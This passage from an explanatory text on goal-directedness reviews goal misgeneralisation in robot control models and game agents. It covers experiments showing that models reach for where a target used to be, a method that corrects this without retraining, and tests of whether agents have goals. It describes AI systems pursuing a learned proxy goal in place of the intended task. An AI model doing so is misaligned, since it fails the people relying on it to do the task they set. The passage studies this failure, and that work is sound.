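In one task, the robot was told to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the robot closed its gripper on air. It made almost the same movements when they changed the instruction to "xxx".

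This might look like the water cooler again, with the robot going to the place where the bottle used to be. But the robot could be taking its cue from the scene, with the instruction playing no part, or from the instruction, which it associates with a place. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated these possibilities in six models. They first swapped the requested object with another one. Then they restored the scene and requested a different object in it. They recorded where the gripper first closed:

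| Model | Requested object moved | Different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA, SmolVLA | Its old place | The place where the scene's original target stood |
| π0, π0-FAST | Its old place | The place where the new target had stood in its own training scenes |
| π0.5 | Usually its old place, but the object itself in 42 of 200 attempts | Usually the place where the new target had stood in its own training scenes |

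The models in the top row follow the scene. Those in the other rows respond to the instruction, but mostly use it to recall a place. When Zhang and colleagues moved the object and changed nothing else, all six models usually returned to its old place. That test alone therefore could not distinguish these two behaviours.

π0.5 was a special case because it seemed to detect where the moved object was. After Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle, the part of the network that processes its name shifted towards the bottle's new position in the image. They then blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the arm. One goes through the camera image, where the network uses the object's name to locate it. The other goes directly from the instruction to the movements. Using a stricter count of successful reaches, they found:

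| Change to the network | Reaches for the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Image route blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The image route therefore leads the arm towards the object, while the direct route pulls it towards the object's old position. With the direct route blocked, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts in the original scenes. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so they conflict only when the object moves.

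Zhang and colleagues used this discovery to correct the robot without retraining it. At each step, their method calculates how much each route contributes to the planned movement, then strengthens the image route and removes the contribution of the direct one:

corrected movement = planned movement + a × image contribution − direct contribution

Suppose positive numbers mean right, towards the moved object, and the robot plans to move at −2. If the image route contributes +3 and the direct route −4, then with a = 1 the corrected movement is −2 + 3 − (−4) = +5, and the arm goes right. On a standard set of tasks with moved objects, the robot reached the target in 52.6% of attempts with the method, up from 22.0% without it, and fully succeeded in 40.8%, up from 16.6%.

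Nearly half the attempts still missed the target, so removing one misleading influence was not enough. The experiment also casts doubt on the assumption that a network must have a single goal. π0.5 had learned both to go to the object and to go to the object's usual place, and training had not favoured one over the other.

### Is "goal" only the observer's word?

A sceptic can object that none of these agents has a goal. On this view, the CoinRun agent just runs right, and "it wants to reach the end" is only an observer's description of that behaviour. Brooks had already warned that observers credit robots with more structure than they contain.

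Shah and colleagues define a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal in a given setting if we can view the system as doing that task well there. The system doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want to achieve it, and its behaviour may be consistent with several goals at once. For goal misgeneralisation, they also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which roughly means that it could learn the task there with a little extra training.

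An explicit goal inside the machine would still need interpretation. Agre said that Pengi doesn't understand what it is doing, but he saw no reason to credit a planner with more understanding merely because its representations are more explicit. The statement ON(A,B) in a planner's memory is a goal only because the rest of the planner works to make it true.

Langosco and colleagues tried to measure whether an agent is pursuing a goal, using a method devised by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. The method considers an agent's path across a grid and compares the explanation that the agent is heading for some square with the explanation that it is a simple device reacting to whatever is in front of it. It gave the goal explanation a probability of 99.99% when the agent went efficiently to where the target used to be, and about 7% when the agent wandered at random until it met a memorised route.

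This shows that the distinction can be made precise, but not that the trained agents pass the test. Langosco and colleagues constructed the paths themselves to imitate different kinds of failure, and they acknowledge that the calculation becomes impractical in large environments. The result also depends on how simple the rival device is. Theirs reacts only to the kind of square it faces, whereas Pengi's circuit can compare distances and check for clear paths. The goal explanation might have less of an advantage over a device with those abilities. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but not how low the reward must be to count as a failure.

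A better reply to the sceptic is that knowing an agent's goal can let an observer predict much of its behaviour in situations the observer has not yet seen, without knowing each move in advance. A fixed sequence of button presses would soon have killed the CoinRun character in a new level, but the agent dealt with new obstacles and still went right. The agent with the misleading partner also followed that partner along new paths rather than repeating an old one.

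Results from Brown and Young's agents make this argument quantitative. They gave each object a score and predicted how often an agent would choose one object over another from the difference between their scores. If A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, the agent should choose A over B about 73% of the time, B over C about 73%, and A over C about 88%. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. In 89.73% of the test pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The training did not require this consistency, so an agent could have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores would have described well.

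There is less reason to attribute a goal to the robot that grasped at air. It repeated almost the same movement after Zhou and colleagues removed the object and replaced the instruction with nonsense, which they interpret as memorisation. Reaching the empty place would more plausibly be the robot's goal if the arm could get there from new starting positions and around new obstacles.

Predicting a system well from its behaviour doesn't reveal what is happening inside it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* argues that there is no established way to attribute goals reliably, and that researchers need to examine a system's internal representations as well as its behaviour. The experiments on π0.5 support this. From its behaviour alone, an observer might have concluded that it usually couldn't find the moved object, but another influence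 was often overriding the information it had.

The observer's description of Herbert's goal can still be tested. "Herbert collects rubbish" and "Herbert collects can-shaped things" both fit everything it did in the office. If the predictions from its design are right, Herbert would also take a full can left on a desk, which would fit only the second description.
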